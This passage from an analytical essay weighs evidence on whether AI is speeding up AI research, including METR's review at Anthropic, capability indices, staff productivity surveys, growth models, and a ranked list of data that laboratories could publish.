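The index could also understate automation, because it weights tasks by the staff time they take. When AI does so much of a task that people spend little time on it, the task loses most of its weight. Anthropic could avoid this by using weights from an earlier date.

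The rise from under 1% to 26% fits both accounts. The model may have improved enough to lead more tasks, or staff may have handed over more work because running copies had become cheap. The index doesn't record how many copies worked on a task or how much faster the task went.

In Tadepalli's model, if AI can do 26% of research tasks and σ is 0.61, a rough estimate is that unlimited copies of the AI could raise research output only about 2.2-fold. The true limit is probably higher, since AI also speeds up the work it doesn't lead.

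A public task list would let outsiders compare laboratories if several companies rated themselves on the same tasks. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* is a first attempt at such a list, modelled on those that economists use to track automation. It divides a frontier company's research into six categories and over sixty tasks, and rates each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

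### Whether AI has doubled the pace of progress

Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but the company did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026).

METR reported in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic had let METR's researchers interview staff and examine internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, according to a summary by Globaia.

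METR's doubling and Anthropic's statement are compatible because they use different baselines. Anthropic compared its research with what would have happened without AI, while METR compared it with an earlier period. For October, METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup. On that estimate, progress without AI would have been 1.2 times the earlier rate instead of twice, so AI made it about 1.7 times as fast. The full effect may be somewhat larger, since AI was already helping a little during the earlier period.

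METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speedup, though it thought other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. It found that the speedup came mainly from AI helping human researchers. This finding is the best current evidence for the recursive-speedup account.

But it doesn't exclude the other account. With training compute ruled out, more inference compute could still explain the gain, since a researcher with 20 agents has more help than one with two even if the agents are no better. The published findings don't show how much of the gain came from running more agents and how much from using better ones.

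Anthropic redacted some of the evidence that might settle this. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said that he shared many of METR's conclusions and that AI was speeding up research, though by an amount that was hard to state exactly. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

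thezvi adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without people, less than a year away. That requires the growth rate to keep rising. A single doubling is also what the labour-expansion account predicts while AI's share of research labour grows, and in that case the rate would level off.

### The trend in capabilities

Public benchmark scores have risen more steadily. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026. That is a rise of about 15 points a year, roughly the rate Epoch AI has reported since 2024. If a strong self-sustaining loop had been running since then, the rate should have climbed.

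The index sped up in April 2024, and METR's time horizons sped up by less that October. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, this roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful answers. People were probably responsible for most of that change, since AI systems did little research at the time. A new training method can thus speed up the trend without extra copies or AI improving AI.

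The index tracks the best score from any company, so if Anthropic started behind, its rate of progress could double while the index kept rising steadily. METR also saw models that the public index leaves out. According to thezvi, one could read the results from public models alone as a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no other change in the rate of progress. Including recent internal models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold.

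The size of the speedup also depends on when the analyst assumes it began. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports two of Anthropic's estimates. If the trend changed with Claude Opus 4.5, progress rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. If it changed with Opus 4.6, progress rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3. The larger estimate depends on very few models, released over a couple of months.

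Measurement error is large over such short periods. Epoch's uncertainty interval for Gemini 3 Pro is 151.5 to 158.4, and that uncertainty alone means the annual rise since then could be anywhere between about 10 and 18 points. The index could easily miss a 1.3-fold speedup that lasted less than a year. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes the more basic objection that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development.

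### What researchers report, and what AI does alone

Staff surveys are an attempt to measure that speedup directly. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. This is well below the fourfold gain Anthropic's engineers reported for Mythos Preview.

When staff become more productive, overall progress speeds up by a smaller factor. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress through faster staff would take a roughly 40-fold productivity gain, about ten times the gain it observed. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. It guesses that making labour about five times as fast would be enough, and reads the AI Futures Project's model as implying about eight times.

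If progress rises with a constant power of labour speed, a genuine fourfold gain in that speed would make progress 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's conversion, 1.6 times on the AI Futures one and 1.8 times on Redwood's. METR's estimates imply about 1.7, close to Redwood's figure. But the agreement could be a coincidence, since the fourfold figure is probably too high and METR measured progress several months later.

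An engineer who supervises twice as many agents would report a gain in productivity even if the models had not improved, so a reported gain does not by itself support the recursive-speedup account. Surveys could separate the two causes by asking engineers how much slower their work would go with half as many agents, and how much slower with last year's model.

Evidence on what AI can do alone is more relevant to whether copies can replace researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that on problems with a measurable target, such as making code run faster, AI systems generally beat people given eight to 40 hours. The same systems solve few complex debugging problems. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Trehan and Chopra (2026), who studied four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses both in choosing ideas and in carrying them out.

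METR's findings at Anthropic fit this mixed picture. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers described "signs of life". For those parts, adding copies doesn't yet add independent researchers. The labour-expansion account is therefore weakest today where it depends on a copy being a complete researcher, and stronger where copies take over well-defined pieces of a project.

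### Signs in the wider economy

William Nordhaus looked for similar signs in national statistics in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He argued that computing can make economic growth accelerate without limit only if it substitutes easily for other inputs. One sign would be a rising share of income going to capital, and to computing in particular. Most of his tests suggested that such acceleration was not near. The tests are better suited to studying the economic loop than to choosing between the two accounts of AI research, because either account could be right inside a laboratory long before the effect appears in national income.

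Research budgets outside AI might show an effect sooner. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) found that equipment and software took between 3% and 20% of research spending in American science and engineering fields, and about 4% in academic research as a whole. They estimated from 151 image-recognition models that research using deep learning would be roughly five times as capital-intensive as ordinary research in those fields.

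In their growth model, raising capital's share of research spending from a ninth to a third doubles long-run productivity growth, given their values for the other parameters. They estimate that widespread use of deep learning in research would raise productivity growth to between 1.7 and 2 times its average over the past 70 years.

If biologists and engineers began to spend a much larger share of their budgets on computing, the labour-expansion account would apply outside AI companies too. Otherwise, faster progress in AI might have little effect on other sciences. The estimates come from image recognition before 2022, so we can't tell from them whether this shift has begun.

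Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, relate AI progress to both computing and researchers over several decades. Their formula is

output = productivity × computing^0.2 × researchers^0.8

The exponents come from the share of income that American research organisations pay to staff, and were not fitted to the history of AI. With these exponents, doubling computing power raises output by about 15%. Computing power doubled roughly every two years, which by itself would double output every ten years, and AI papers and patents doubled about that often.

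Benchmark performance improved faster, doubling every 2.5 to 3 years on an index that Douglas and Verstyuk built from 8,858 combinations of tasks and datasets. They suggest that AI's share of all computing was growing. If the computing used for AI doubled every six months, as it did for individual landmark models between 2010 and 2022, output would double every 2.5 years under the formula.

This formula is a useful baseline because it explains fast progress without AI doing any research. A recursive speedup should appear as progress that growth in computing and staff can't explain. But the formula treats computing as equipment for human researchers, so its exponent of 0.2 doesn't estimate what extra AI copies would add. It also fits one productivity level to a long period, so it is poorly suited to detecting a change within a year or two.

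Economy-wide productivity would be a late and unreliable signal. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. They also show how AI could get much better at improving algorithms while improving slowly at the broader work that most of the economy needs. Flat productivity statistics would therefore be compatible with either account of what happens inside laboratories.

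### The data laboratories could publish

Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, in their METR note, say that laboratories released a lot of useful data over the preceding six months but could release much more. Cunningham and colleagues list what they would like to see. Ranked by how well each item would separate the two accounts, the main requests are:

1. *Results of randomised trials.* They ask for trials that measure the gain from a more capable model, and for trials that vary labour and experimental compute. Combining the two would come close to the experiment described above.
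2. *Computing used to run AI researchers.* Monthly figures for each model would show whether progress followed the number of copies or the arrival of better models.
3. *The share of technical advances that AI produced.* This would show directly whether AI is improving AI, especially if the laboratory also gave the size of each advance. It wouldn't show whether the advances came from many copies or from good ones.
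4. *Growth in algorithmic efficiency.* Separate figures for training and inference, at several model sizes, would do most to show whether an acceleration could sustain itself. In Tadepalli's simulations it does so in none of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth, and in 85% of those with the fastest. But greater efficiency adds copies under both accounts, so these figures would do less to separate them.
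5. *Experimental compute, by purpose and over time.* A cheap supplement is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. If they answered 1.2, 1.3 and 1.9 times (invented figures), researchers and computing would each be holding the other back, because the two separate gains multiply to only 1.56.
6. *Staff numbers, total research spending and training compute since 2024.* Splitting staff into researchers and engineers would improve estimates of how fast research input grows. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing that growth rate would remove 11% of the uncertainty about an explosion, far less than knowing the rate of efficiency growth.
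7. *Revenue and the cost of raising money.* These would help to measure the economic loop, but they reveal little about what happens once the money reaches a laboratory.

McCandlish said that revealing exactly what drives Anthropic's speedup would be commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. This concern applies most to a detailed list of technical advances and much less to the results of a randomised trial, because a laboratory could report that four times as many copies doubled its progress without describing any method the copies discovered.
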